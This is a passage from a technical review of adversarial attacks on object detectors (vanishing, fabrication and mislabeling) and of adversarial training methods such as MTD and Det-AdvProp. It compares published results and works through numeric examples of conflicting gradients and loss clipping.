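| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

All the attacks sharply reduce mAP, but their ranking differs between detector families. Vanishing reduces YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero, while SSD512 keeps 9.90 under vanishing and only 0.77 under least-likely mislabeling. Chow and colleagues don't explain the gap. It may arise partly because SSD has no objectness score, so to make a dog vanish, the attack has to move probability from the dog class to the background class. The cutoff for reporting a detection may matter too. With SSD's original cutoff of 0.01, a dog box whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.05 would still be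 reported, and it can still count toward mAP if few false dog boxes rank above it. If a mislabeling attack turns the dog box into a cat box, it counts as an error at any score.

The Faster R-CNN result fits this explanation. By default, that detector discards any detection scoring below 0.70, and in *Understanding Object Detection* the vanishing attack cut its mAP from 67.37 to 0.14. But a vanishing attack can also target the object-or-not scores in the detector's first stage, so the cutoff may not be the main reason for the drop.

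The revised fabrication attack was stronger on every detector that appears in both papers. Chow and colleagues report that it reduced mAP to 0.25 instead of 1.41 for YOLOv3 with Darknet53 on VOC, and to 0.50 instead of 8.34 for SSD512. Something besides the formula must also have changed. *Understanding Object Detection* includes an untargeted attack that increases the whole loss measured against the true objects. Its formula is nearly the same as that of the old fabrication attack, which used the detector's own detections as the reference, yet it left SSD512 with 0.74 mAP, far below the old attack's 8.34.

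A vanishing attack can also work without computing a new perturbation for each image, though less well. Chow and colleagues trained one fixed perturbation per detector on 12,800 images, with the same budget, and added it to every test image. These perturbations reduced mAP on VOC to 14.16 for YOLOv3 with Darknet53 and 46.17 for SSD512, so SSD was again less vulnerable to vanishing. For the MobileNetV1 version of YOLOv3, the perturbation took eight hours to train but about a thousandth of a second to apply, compared with 0.37 seconds for a perturbation computed for one image.

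### One low score, three different failures

The goals damage mAP in different ways. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a test set contains four dogs and one cat, and the detector finds all five with the right labels. Average precision is then 1 for both classes. Now consider three attacks:

| What happens | Recall for dogs | Precision for dogs | Average precision, dogs | Average precision, cats |
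|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs vanish | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Twelve false dogs appear, three ranked ahead of each real one | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The detector calls three dogs cats and ranks them above the real cat | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average precision for dogs is 0.25 in each case. In the top row the detector misses most dogs. In the middle row it finds every dog, but twelve of its sixteen dog detections are false. Mislabeling lowers recall for the object's true class and precision for the wrong one. Chow and colleagues describe vanishing as a loss of recall and both fabrication and mislabeling as losses of precision. That is right for vanishing and for fabrication that leaves the real detections unchanged, but it omits the recall lost when mislabeled dogs are no longer reported as dogs. *TOG* fabrication should also reduce recall somewhat, because it lowers real objects'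 scores.

False boxes lower average precision only if they outrank correct ones, so an attacker who fabricates objects has to give their boxes high confidence scores. The false boxes in Chow and colleagues' examples have high scores.

An attack that makes a detector report nothing and one that makes it report objects everywhere can both reduce mAP to nearly zero, but counting detections distinguishes them. In *Understanding Object Detection*, Chow and colleagues counted the objects that YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN reported at various confidence cutoffs. Vanishing attacks greatly reduced the number at every cutoff, fabrication attacks greatly increased it, and mislabeling attacks left it almost the same as on clean images. Yet mAP for YOLOv3 on VOC was between 0.25 and 3.15 under all of these attacks.

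Chow and colleagues therefore give each goal its own success rate. For vanishing, it is the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box in the attacked image sufficiently overlaps. For fabrication, it is the share of images with more detections after the attack, and for mislabeling, the share of objects whose box stays in place and takes the chosen wrong label. However, the fabrication rate counts an image with one extra box the same as an image with a hundred. The vanishing rate ignores labels, so it doesn't count a dog reported as a cat, though it does count a dog whose box has moved too far.

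The mislabeling rate also shows how much control the attacker has over the labels. Most objects took exactly the target label when the target was the most likely wrong class, but fewer than 80% did when it was the least likely class. Nearly every object still got some wrong label in the second case, so an attacker can succeed more often by accepting any wrong label than by requiring a particular one.

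Which failure matters most depends on what the detector is used for. For traffic lights, *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) treats mislabeling as the realistic threat. A car with a stored map of traffic lights can detect that one is missing, and fabricated lights produce implausible output, but a green light that the detector classifies as red is harder to dismiss. For pedestrians, the obvious danger is vanishing. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) studies only that goal, and investigates whether the difficulty of making a person vanish can be predicted from the clean image. mAP gives no extra weight to either error.

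### Which loss each goal uses

The goals don't match the training losses one to one, and the match depends on how a detector represents "nothing here":

| Goal | Detector with an objectness score, such as YOLOv3 | Detector with a background class, such as SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Lower the objectness loss for an empty list | Lower the classification loss for an all-background image |
| Fabrication | Raise the same loss | Raise the same loss |
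| Mislabeling | Lower the class loss for a wrong label | Lower the classification loss for a wrong label |

In YOLOv3, vanishing and mislabeling thus use separate parts of the loss. In SSD both use the classification loss, and only the target differs. This affects what a plain class attack does. On a dog box in SSD, such an attack raises $-\log p(\text{dog})$, and the loss is the same whether the lost probability goes to cat or to background. One box may be mislabeled and the next may vanish. The class loss in YOLOv3 doesn't include objectness, so a class attack there is more likely to change the label, although it can still hide an object by lowering every class probability. (It can also disturb the objectness indirectly, through the shared backbone.)

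Chow and colleagues describe the mislabeling attack as focused on the classification loss, but the formula in both papers uses the full loss. Only the labels on the list are false. The other loss terms keep the boxes and their objectness close to the clean output, which an attack on the classification loss alone would not do.

Moving a box is not one of the three goals, but a pure box attack mixes the effects of vanishing and fabrication, because a displaced box is both a missed object and a false detection. Daedalus, an attack mentioned in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, manipulates the predicted boxes to attack non-maximum suppression. Duplicates that survive suppression are also a kind of fabrication, even though no background box had to gain objectness.

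An attack on the total loss does not control which kind of error the detector makes. Chow and colleagues show four photographs on which they attacked Faster R-CNN with the untargeted version of TOG. In three, the detector reported false objects and none of the real ones. In the fourth, a picture of two cats, it reported nothing. When they used the vanishing attack instead, it reported nothing in any of the four.

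A perturbation made for one detector can also cause a different kind of error on another. Chow and colleagues tested perturbations made for SSD300 on a photograph of a cyclist against other models. The least-likely mislabeling attack, which made SSD300 label both the person and the bicycle as buses, made SSD512 report additional false objects instead. This single example doesn't show how often the kind of error changes.

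### Tests on detection transformers

Attacks on convolutional detectors target proposals, preset boxes or objectness scores. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that transformer-based detectors have none of these. Attackers can still pursue the same goals, because these detectors also need a way to indicate that no object is present. DETR, on which many of them are based, outputs a fixed number of predictions, each of which can take the class "no object". An attack can make objects vanish by pushing every prediction towards that class.

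Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested vanishing and fabrication separately on twelve transformer detectors. Their general attack, AFOG, combines a class loss with a box loss and learns a map that strengthens the perturbation in vulnerable parts of the image. The vanishing version aims at an empty list. The fabrication version removes the usual confidence cutoff of 0.5, so the list takes in the detector's many doubtful guesses, and sets the score of each guess to 1. The attack then steers the image towards this long list, whereas both TOG formulas for fabrication only steer it away from a reference. All versions used a budget of 0.031 and ten steps on MS-COCO images. These are some of the results in mAP, which here is presumably COCO's stricter average over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95:

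| Detector | Clean | General attack | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Vanishing did more damage than the general attack on eleven of the twelve detectors, and fabrication did so on seven. DETA seems fairly robust under the general attack, with 25.6 mAP left, but its mAP falls to 3.7 under vanishing. Yahn and colleagues describe fabrication as an attack on the bounding-box task, which conflicts with the mapping above. But their formula uses both the class loss and the box loss, and a low-confidence prediction can become a reported object only if its class score rises.

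In the results of Yahn and colleagues, how detectors compare depends on the attack's goal. DETA keeps six times as much mAP as DETR under the general attack, but slightly less than DETR under the vanishing attack. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers a far larger set of 61 object detectors, but attacks them only with PGD and a close relative of it, both untargeted, and summarises each detector by its lowest mAP. The stated reasons are that generic attacks work on every architecture without adaptation, and that the benchmark is meant to compare detectors rather than provide absolute scores. AFOG isn't the same attack as plain PGD, so the benchmark's rankings might hold up better across attack goals, but untargeted attacks alone can't show whether they do.

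*Out-of-the-box* (2025) describes black-box attacks, which need no access to the detector's weights. They remove, relabel or add detections by altering the pixels that a detection depends on. In these tests, the transformer detector RT-DETR was noticeably harder to fool than YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) tests the untargeted attack and all three goals on Faster R-CNN and DETR. Both detectors train on a weighted sum of a classification loss and a box loss, and the classes include "no object". To make objects vanish, the attack lowers this sum for an empty list of target objects, and to fabricate objects it raises the sum for the same list, as in *Understanding Object Detection*. An empty list has no boxes to match, so both attacks should act through the classification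 loss. For mislabeling, the target is the most likely wrong class.

On Faster R-CNN and PASCAL VOC, all the attacks lowered average precision by similar amounts, to almost zero at perturbation strengths of 4 and above, but vanishing attacks were much harder to detect than the others. Görnhardt and colleagues built an alarm that checks the class outputs of predicted objects for inconsistencies. It rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time for the untargeted and mislabeling attacks, 95% for fabrication and only 71% for vanishing, where chance is 50%. When set to go off on 5% of clean images, it caught 82% of mislabeling attacks and 1.7% of vanishing attacks. They attribute the difference to vanishing attacks making the detector classify regions as background with high confidence, which leaves few predicted objects for the alarm to check.

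The weakness is partly specific to this kind of alarm. An older method, feature squeezing, runs the detector on the original image and on simplified copies and compares the outputs. In the same experiment it recognised vanishing attacks at a rate of 83.5%, slightly higher than its rates for the other attacks, but it needed three times as much computation. The gap was also much smaller for Görnhardt and colleagues' own alarm on MS-COCO, where it recognised vanishing attacks at a rate of 70.5% and the other attacks at rates between 72.6% and 75.1%.

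## Training on the more harmful of two single-branch attacks

Zhang and Wang made one of the first attempts to train a robust detector. Their method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), attacks the classification loss and the box loss separately and trains on whichever of the two attacked images has the higher total loss. Following the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues would mean attacking the total loss directly, but Zhang and Wang argue that increasing each loss requires different pixel changes, so an attack on their sum is a poor compromise.

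### The argument from conflicting gradients

Zhang and Wang support the argument with two plots. One shows the gradient of the class loss with respect to the pixels against that of the box loss, with one point per pixel value. The points don't lie along a diagonal, as they would if the two gradients matched. The gradients partly agree in direction, but for some pixel values a change that raises one loss lowers the other. They also differ in size, so one loss can dominate the sum.

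For the other plot, Zhang and Wang attacked a single image many times, each time starting from a different random point within the budget. They plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional points close together on a flat map. The class-attacked and box-attacked images covered two regions that partly overlapped. Zhang and Wang take the overlap as a sign that each attack also harms the other task, and the parts that don't overlap as a sign of conflict. Choi and Tian later made a similar map for YOLOv4, using an image from the driving dataset KITTI, and found no overlap between the two regions.

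The plots are good evidence that the two attacks move images to different regions. They don't show that an attack on the total loss is weak, because neither plot includes images attacked that way or gives the loss that any attack reached.

From the conflict Zhang and Wang conclude that the training attack should never mix the two gradients. In the notation used earlier for the class attack $A_{cls}$ and the box attack $A_{box}$, they replace the min-max formula with

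$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x' \in \{A_{cls}(x),\, A_{box}(x)\}} L(\theta, x', y).$$

The inner maximization is now over two images instead of every image within the budget. It keeps the image with the higher total loss $L$, and training still adjusts the weights to lower $L$.

### The algorithm line by line

Each training step takes a random batch of 32 labelled images and does the following for each image $x$:

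1. Pick a random starting point $\tilde{x}$ within the budget of 8 around $x$.
2. Take one full FGSM step on the classification loss: $x_{cls} = \Pi\big(\tilde{x} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{cls}(\tilde{x}))\big)$.
3. Go back to $\tilde{x}$ and take the same kind of step on the box loss: $x_{box} = \Pi\big(\tilde{x} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{box}(\tilde{x}))\big)$.
4. Compute the total loss of $x_{cls}$ and of $x_{box}$.
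5. Keep the image with the higher total loss and discard the other.

The weights then take an ordinary training step that lowers the average total loss of the 32 images kept.

Because of the random start, the attack doesn't change every pixel value by the full budget. For example, if a pixel value should go up and starts 3 below its original value, the step of 8 takes it to 5 above. If it starts 3 above, the step takes it to 11 above and the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to 8. With uniformly random starts, about half of the pixel values end at the edge of the budget, and the average change is 6.

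Suppose the class step on an image of a dog produces a classification loss of 5.0 and a box loss of 1.2, and the box step produces 3.1 and 2.4. The totals are 6.2 and 5.5, so MTD trains on the class-attacked image. The weight update still lowers both losses on that image, even though the attack targeted only the classification loss. The choice depends on how the detector weights its losses. If the box loss counted double, the totals would be 7.4 and 7.9, and MTD would train on the box-attacked image instead.

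MTD takes somewhat more computation than one-step training on the total loss because it computes two attack gradients per image instead of one and evaluates both results. It never trains on clean images.

Later papers use the name MTD for slightly different procedures. Li and colleagues describe it as taking the larger of the classification loss and the box loss for each object and maximising the sum over all objects. Such an attack can raise the classification loss of a dog and the box loss of a bicycle in the same image, so it mixes the two losses, which Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) uses MTD as a test attack and describes it as alternating between the two branches.

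### Results on PASCAL VOC

Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch with four different training attacks and tested each model at a budget of 8. Their name for the model trained on the total loss is CON, for "conventional". The scores are in mAP:

| Training attack | Clean | Class attack | DAG | Box attack | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Class attack | 46.7 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
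| Box attack | 51.9 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 43.6 |
| Total-loss attack (CON) | 38.7 | 18.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 40.8 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 44.9 |

Every kind of adversarial training makes the detector much more robust but lowers its score on clean images by at least 20 points. MTD beats total-loss training in every column, by 10.8 points under the class attack and by 2.1 to 9.3 points in the others. Compared with training on class attacks alone, MTD scores 7.3 points higher under the class attack, but the two models are within 1.5 points of each other under the box attack, DAG and RAP.

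The class-trained model resists box attacks better than the box-trained model, with 32.2 mAP compared with 26.5. So training on box attacks isn't necessarily the best protection against misplaced boxes. The shared backbone is one likely reason, since training against class attacks also stabilizes the features used to predict box offsets. Another possible reason is that SSD's classification loss covers background boxes, so a class attack may affect more of the network than a box attack. Zhang and Wang don't test either explanation.

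*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found a similar effect in a network that both classifies and localises in CT images. Training on classification attacks alone also made the network's localisation more robust, especially against small perturbations. Adding a localisation attack improved localisation further without reducing classification robustness.

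The table also has the reverse result, that the box-trained model resists class attacks slightly better than the class-trained one, with 23.7 against 21.8. This result is doubtful. DAG, which uses only class scores, reduces the box-trained model to 17.2 and the class-trained one to 28.0. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, reprint what they describe as the original results for these two models, with the same clean scores of 46.7 and 51.9. In their table, a ten-step class attack leaves the class-trained model with 23.6 and the box-trained one with 14.6. Under a ten-step box attack, the class-trained model is ahead by 33.4 to 27.9, as it is in the first table.

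Oddly, the total-loss model also scores higher under RAP (40.8) than on clean images (38.7). Zhang and Wang's MTD model shows a similar pattern, scoring between 49.1 and 49.5 on images with perturbations made for other detectors and 48.0 on clean ones. Zhang and Wang do not comment on the difference. Since the training uses only attacked images, a model may do a little better on slightly perturbed images than on clean ones. If so, the clean scores understate what the models have learned, most of all for the total-loss model.

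Zhang and Wang also applied MTD to other detectors and backbones. Under DAG, the models trained with MTD scored between 22.9 and 29.4 mAP, while undefended detectors scored at most 0.5. On MS-COCO, MTD raised an SSD's score under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered its clean score from 39.8 to 27.8. These tests show that MTD is useful for more than one design. However, Zhang and Wang compared it only with standard training in these tests, so the evidence that MTD is better than total-loss training comes from one detector on one dataset.

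### Does mixing the gradients weaken the attack?

If an attack's strength is the total loss it reaches, an exact attack on the total loss can't be weaker than MTD. Both of MTD's candidates lie within the budget, and the total-loss attack takes the maximum over all images within the same budget:

$$\max_{x' \in \{x_{cls},\, x_{box}\}} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x').$$

The inequality holds no matter how much the two gradients conflict. MTD ranks its candidates by total loss, and by that measure the exact total-loss attack is at least as good as either of them.

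In practice, training attacks are approximate, and MTD takes a single step. The conclusion still holds if the losses are roughly linear within the budget. Let $c_i$ and $b_i$ be the class and box gradients at pixel value $i$. A change of $\delta_i$ to each pixel value then raises the total loss by $\sum_i \delta_i (c_i + b_i)$. With every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the largest possible increase is

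$$\epsilon \sum_i |c_i + b_i|,$$

and the FGSM step on the total loss reaches exactly this value.

Take an image with only two pixel values, a class gradient of $(3, -1)$ and a box gradient of $(-1, 2)$. The gradients conflict at both pixel values. Their sum is $(2, 1)$, so the total-loss step raises both values:

| Attack | Change to the pixel values | Classification loss | Box loss | Total loss |
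|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class attack | $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ | $+4\epsilon$ | $-3\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |
| Box attack | $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ | $-4\epsilon$ | $+3\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
| Total-loss attack | $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ | $+2\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+3\epsilon$ |

MTD would keep the class-attacked image, which raises the total loss by only a third as much as the total-loss step does. The box attack lowers the total loss because it reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the box loss. When the gradients conflict, an attack on one loss can reduce the other and so offset its own increase in the total, which attacking the sum avoids.

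Because of this conflict, however, the total-loss attack can cause fewer errors than a single-branch attack even when it raises the total loss more. In the example, it raises the classification loss by half as much as the class attack does, and the box loss by a third as much as the box attack does. Detection errors have thresholds, so these smaller increases may not cause an error. If the dog's label changes only once the classification loss has risen by $3\epsilon$, the class attack changes the label and the total-loss attack doesn't.

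*DRIFT* (2026) reports that conflicting gradients also weakened attacks in another field, where printed patches target robot-control models that compute an action in several successive steps. A patch trained on the summed objectives for three of these steps succeeded 92% of the time, but one trained on ten steps succeeded only 14.9% of the time. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients with PCGrad before adding them raised the rates to 100% and 30.9%. Even then, the attack on ten steps was far weaker than the attack on three.

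Mixing the two losses seems to weaken attacks on detectors only slightly. Li and colleagues attacked MTD-trained models with a class attack and with a joint attack that balances the object classes. The Faster R-CNN model kept 18.2 mAP under the class attack and 20.7 mAP under the joint attack, so the joint attack was slightly weaker. The SSD model kept 19.6 mAP under both attacks.

Conflicts can also occur within the classification loss. Dunnett and colleagues derive the gradient of this loss for detectors that score each class separately. It combines a term that lowers the correct class's score with terms that raise every other class's score, and these can point in different directions. They conclude that maximising this loss is only an indirect way to push a particular score across its threshold. An image with ten objects adds ten such gradients together. If mixing gradients were always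 harmful, separating the class loss from the box loss would remove only a small part of the problem.

### Other explanations for MTD's gain

Zhang and Wang's MTD model did better than their total-loss model, even though an exact total-loss attack can't be weaker. One possible reason is that a single step of size 8 is too long for the linear approximation, so the total-loss step may reach a lower loss than the gradient predicts. MTD is somewhat protected against this because it computes the real loss of two images and keeps the one with the higher loss. MTD's training images could therefore be stronger in practice, but the advantage would come from choosing between two candidates. A fairer comparison would give the total-loss attack two random starts, or several smaller steps. One could also add the total-loss image to MTD as a third candidate, which could only increase the loss of the image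 kept. Zhang and Wang don't report such tests, or the average total loss of the training images, which would show directly whether mixing made the attack weaker.

The total-loss attack may also have been too strong for the network to learn from. Training on weak attacks usually lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. The box-trained model fits this pattern: it has the highest clean score of the four models and the lowest score under DAG. If mixing had weakened the total-loss attack, the model trained on that attack should also have kept a high clean score, but its score of 38.7 is the lowest of the four. It seems more likely that the network failed to fit very hard training images and therefore did worse on everything.

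Chen, Kung and Chen's experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They wrote their own version of MTD because they found no official code, and they also trained an SSD on a joint attack without capping the losses. The two models had similar clean scores, 46.6 for MTD and 46.9 for joint training, but under a ten-step class attack MTD scored 22.1 and joint training 17.3. The choice of loss was not the only difference between the models, because the MTD version also used a faster training scheme. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute the joint attack's result to one loss dominating the other, which they prevent by capping each loss.

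Zhang and Wang's figures are hard to explain by one gradient dominating the other. If the class gradient were much larger than the box gradient at almost every pixel, the total-loss attack would be nearly identical to the class attack, and models trained on the two attacks should score similarly, but their scores on clean images differ by 8 points. If the box gradient dominated, the total-loss model should resemble the box-trained one, but under DAG it scores 26.4 and the box-trained model 17.2. However, the balance could change from image to image or during training.

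MTD may also help because it trains on class attacks for some images and box attacks for others, so the network learns to cope with both. A control that picked one of the two attacks at random would separate the benefit of this variety from that of picking the more harmful attack. Zhang and Wang don't include such a control, nor do they report how often each attack was the more harmful one. If it was nearly always the class attack, MTD would be almost the same as training on class attacks. That would fit the two methods' similar scores under the box attack, DAG and RAP, but not the 7.3-point gap under the class attack.

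That gap may not be reliable. The table gives one score per model, without repeated runs. Chen, Kung and Chen's version of MTD scored 22.1, which is closer to the 21.8 of Zhang and Wang's class-trained model than to the 29.1 of the original MTD. In later trials by Li and colleagues and by Choi and Tian, total-loss training matched or beat MTD.

Changes to the network can have effects of a similar size. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limited how much each layer of an SSD's backbone and class branch can amplify a change in its input. With the same adversarial training, this raised mAP by up to 15 points under attacks not used in training. Its attacks limit the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so the figure isn't directly comparable with MTD's 10.8-point lead over total-loss training. Still, it suggests that a difference of this size between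 two training runs may not come from the choice of loss.

### Det-AdvProp

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) soon applied the selection rule outside security, in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses adversarial images as extra training data to improve detection on ordinary images and on images with natural faults such as noise or motion blur. It adapts AdvProp, which had improved image classifiers in the same way.

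Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, and AdvProp avoids this by changing how the network normalises features. A batch normalisation layer rescales features using their average and spread over a batch of images. Features of attacked images have different averages from those of clean images, so mixing both kinds in one layer gives statistics that fit neither. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shares all other weights. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked images, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than usual.

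Det-AdvProp makes a class-attacked and a box-attacked version of each image, as MTD does, and keeps the one with the higher total loss. It then trains on the sum of two losses:

$$L(x) + L(x'),$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the attacked image that it kept. The clean image goes through the main normalisation layers and the attacked image through the extra ones. MTD has neither the clean term nor the separate layers. The budget is also much smaller, usually 1 on the 0–255 scale instead of 8.

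Chen, Xie and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp on six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, from D0 to D5. On MS-COCO, it raised mAP, the stricter average over several overlap thresholds, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On COCO-C, a version of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each, the gains were 0.8 to 2.7 points. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary training for three times as long raised D3's mAP on MS-COCO from 46.8 to 47.0, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6.

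They also compared the selection rule with other ways of making the attacked images. In this table, the number before each slash is mAP on clean MS-COCO images and the number after it is mAP on the corrupted ones:

| Training attack | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 / 28.8 | 49.3 / 30.1 | 51.3 / 31.4 |
| Box attack | 47.1 / 30.0 | 49.6 / 31.7 | 51.6 / 33.1 |
| Class attack | 47.2 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 32.6 | 51.7 / 33.6 |
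| Total-loss attack | 47.1 / 30.4 | 49.6 / 32.7 | 51.6 / 33.4 |
| Class and box attacks, both kept | 46.7 / 30.6 | 49.2 / 32.5 | 51.3 / 33.5 |
| The more harmful of the two | 47.6 / 30.8 | 49.8 / 32.8 | 51.8 / 33.7 |

Attacking the total loss did no better than attacking the classification loss alone, except for a 0.1-point gain on corrupted images for D4. Chen, Xie and colleagues take this as support for Zhang and Wang, writing that the two gradients can "even mutually cancel out". But at a budget of 1 the linear approximation should be fairly good, so the total-loss step should reach the highest total loss of the three. The result therefore gives less support to the idea that mixing the gradients produces a weak attack than to the idea that a higher total loss doesn't make an image more useful for training.

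The selection rule comes first in every column, which is the most consistent evidence for it. It leads the total-loss attack by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on clean images and 0.1 to 0.4 on corrupted ones, so repeated training runs would be needed to confirm the difference. Training on class attacks worked better than training on box attacks, by 0.5 to 0.9 points on corrupted images, much as in most of Zhang and Wang's tests.

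One variant trained the detector on both attacked versions of each image, using three sets of normalisation layers. It gave no gain on clean images, although the three detectors trained this way kept the largest or joint-largest share of their clean scores under corruption. Chen, Xie and colleagues suspect that two attacked images for every clean one constrain the network too much. If variety alone explained the benefit of the selection rule, this variant should have done at least as well.

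Other results support the idea that an attack can be too strong for a network to learn from. Chen, Xie and colleagues compared two attacks at a budget of 1. The weaker one pushed the detector towards random wrong outputs, and the stronger one maximised the loss. Training on the weaker attack raised the small D0's score on clean images from 34.3 to 34.7, while training on the stronger one lowered it to 34.0. The large D5 did better with the stronger attack, scoring 51.8 against 51.5. The most useful strength therefore depends on the size of the network. A total-loss attack at a budget of 8 may have been too strong for Zhang and Wang's SSD, but nobody has tested whether a larger network would reverse their ranking.

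Det-AdvProp's advantage in accuracy comes mostly from including clean images in training and normalising them separately. At a budget of 1, Chen, Xie and colleagues also trained EfficientDet with Zhang and Wang's method, which uses the same selection rule but does neither of these things. D3 then scored 45.3 on clean images, 1.5 points less than with ordinary training, and 29.9 on corrupted ones, 1.1 points more. With Det-AdvProp it scored 47.6 and 30.8. The robustness scores are all for natural corruptions or for images from another dataset. Chen, Xie and colleagues don't report results under gradient attacks, so their ranking of the training attacks may not hold for an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

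## Training on attacks that raise both losses together

MTD keeps the class and box gradients apart because they conflict. Chen, Kung and Chen argue for adding them, but with a cap on how much any one loss can contribute. They object to MTD because an image attacked through one loss may leave the detector's other branch working. This is only partly true, since Zhang and Wang found that each attack also degrades the other branch. Chen, Kung and Chen also object to the plain total-loss attack because the losses it sums have no upper limit, so the whole perturbation can go toward raising one loss or attacking one object. In their example photograph, a ten-step total-loss attack with a budget of 8 fools an undefended SSD about some objects but not others.

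### Why a sum favours what is already broken

A gradient attack changes pixels according to the slope of the loss rather than its current value. For the classification loss $-\log p$, the slope with respect to the correct class's raw score has size $1-p$. This is 0.999 for a dog whose probability has fallen to 0.001, and 0.1 for a bicycle that the detector still recognises with a probability of 0.9. Other things being equal, the dog therefore influences the pixel changes about ten times as much as the bicycle, even though the detector already misses the dog. The box loss behaves similarly. Its slope equals the error in an offset while that error is below 1 and stays at 1 for larger errors, so a box that is far out of place still has full influence on the attack, while a well-placed box has almost none.

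This is the reverse of the vanishing attack on YOLOv3, where a box's influence on the attack fades as its objectness falls. Even as the loss goes to infinity, its slope with respect to the raw score can't exceed 1, so Chen, Kung and Chen slightly overstate the danger when they warn that one loss might grow without limit and dominate the rest. A lost object wastes some of the budget, but not necessarily all of it.

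One task can also outweigh the other. Dong and colleagues found that in SSD-based detectors, a class attack raises the classification loss much more than a box attack raises the box loss.

### How a ceiling redirects the attack

Chen, Kung and Chen's remedy comes from work on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on many different images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, computed such a pattern by maximising the average loss over a set of images. Since one misclassified image could push that average up indefinitely, they replaced each image's loss $l$ with a clipped version:

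$$\hat{l} = \min\{l, \beta\}.$$

The clipped loss has the same gradient as the original loss below the ceiling $\beta$. Above the ceiling it is constant, so its gradient is zero and the image no longer affects the attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested clipping on the classifier Inception-V3, using five random subsets of the training data, and found that a ceiling of 9 produced a more damaging pattern than no ceiling.

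Chen, Kung and Chen treat the objects in one image as Shafahi and colleagues treat separate images, since one perturbation has to work against all of them. The analogy is loose because a universal perturbation uses the same pixels in every image, whereas two objects in a photograph mostly occupy different pixels and so should compete less for the perturbation budget.

Suppose, though, that a dog and a bicycle do compete. Each has one candidate box with a classification loss of 0.1, and the attacker can change two pixel values, $u$ and $v$, by up to 8 each in steps of 2. Raising $u$ by one unit adds 1 to the dog's loss and 0.3 to the bicycle's. Raising $v$ by one unit adds 0.5 to the dog's loss but takes 0.3 off the bicycle's. (Real losses are not linear like this.)

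| After step | No ceiling: dog | No ceiling: bicycle | Ceiling of 6: dog | Ceiling of 6: bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Without a ceiling, the sum of the two losses rises with both pixel values, so the attack raises both until they reach the edge of the budget. The dog's probability ends at about 0.000006, while the bicycle's is still 0.90. With a ceiling of 6, the dog's loss exceeds the ceiling after the second step and stops counting, so only the bicycle's gradient remains. The attack then lowers $v$, and by the sixth step the bicycle's probability is down to 0.025. One more step would bring the dog's loss down to 5.1, where it would count again, and the attack would raise $v$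 to increase it.

The clipped attack ends with a lower total loss, 9.8 compared with 12.2, so it is the weaker attack under the min-max formula. But it causes more detection errors, because the detector gets both objects wrong.

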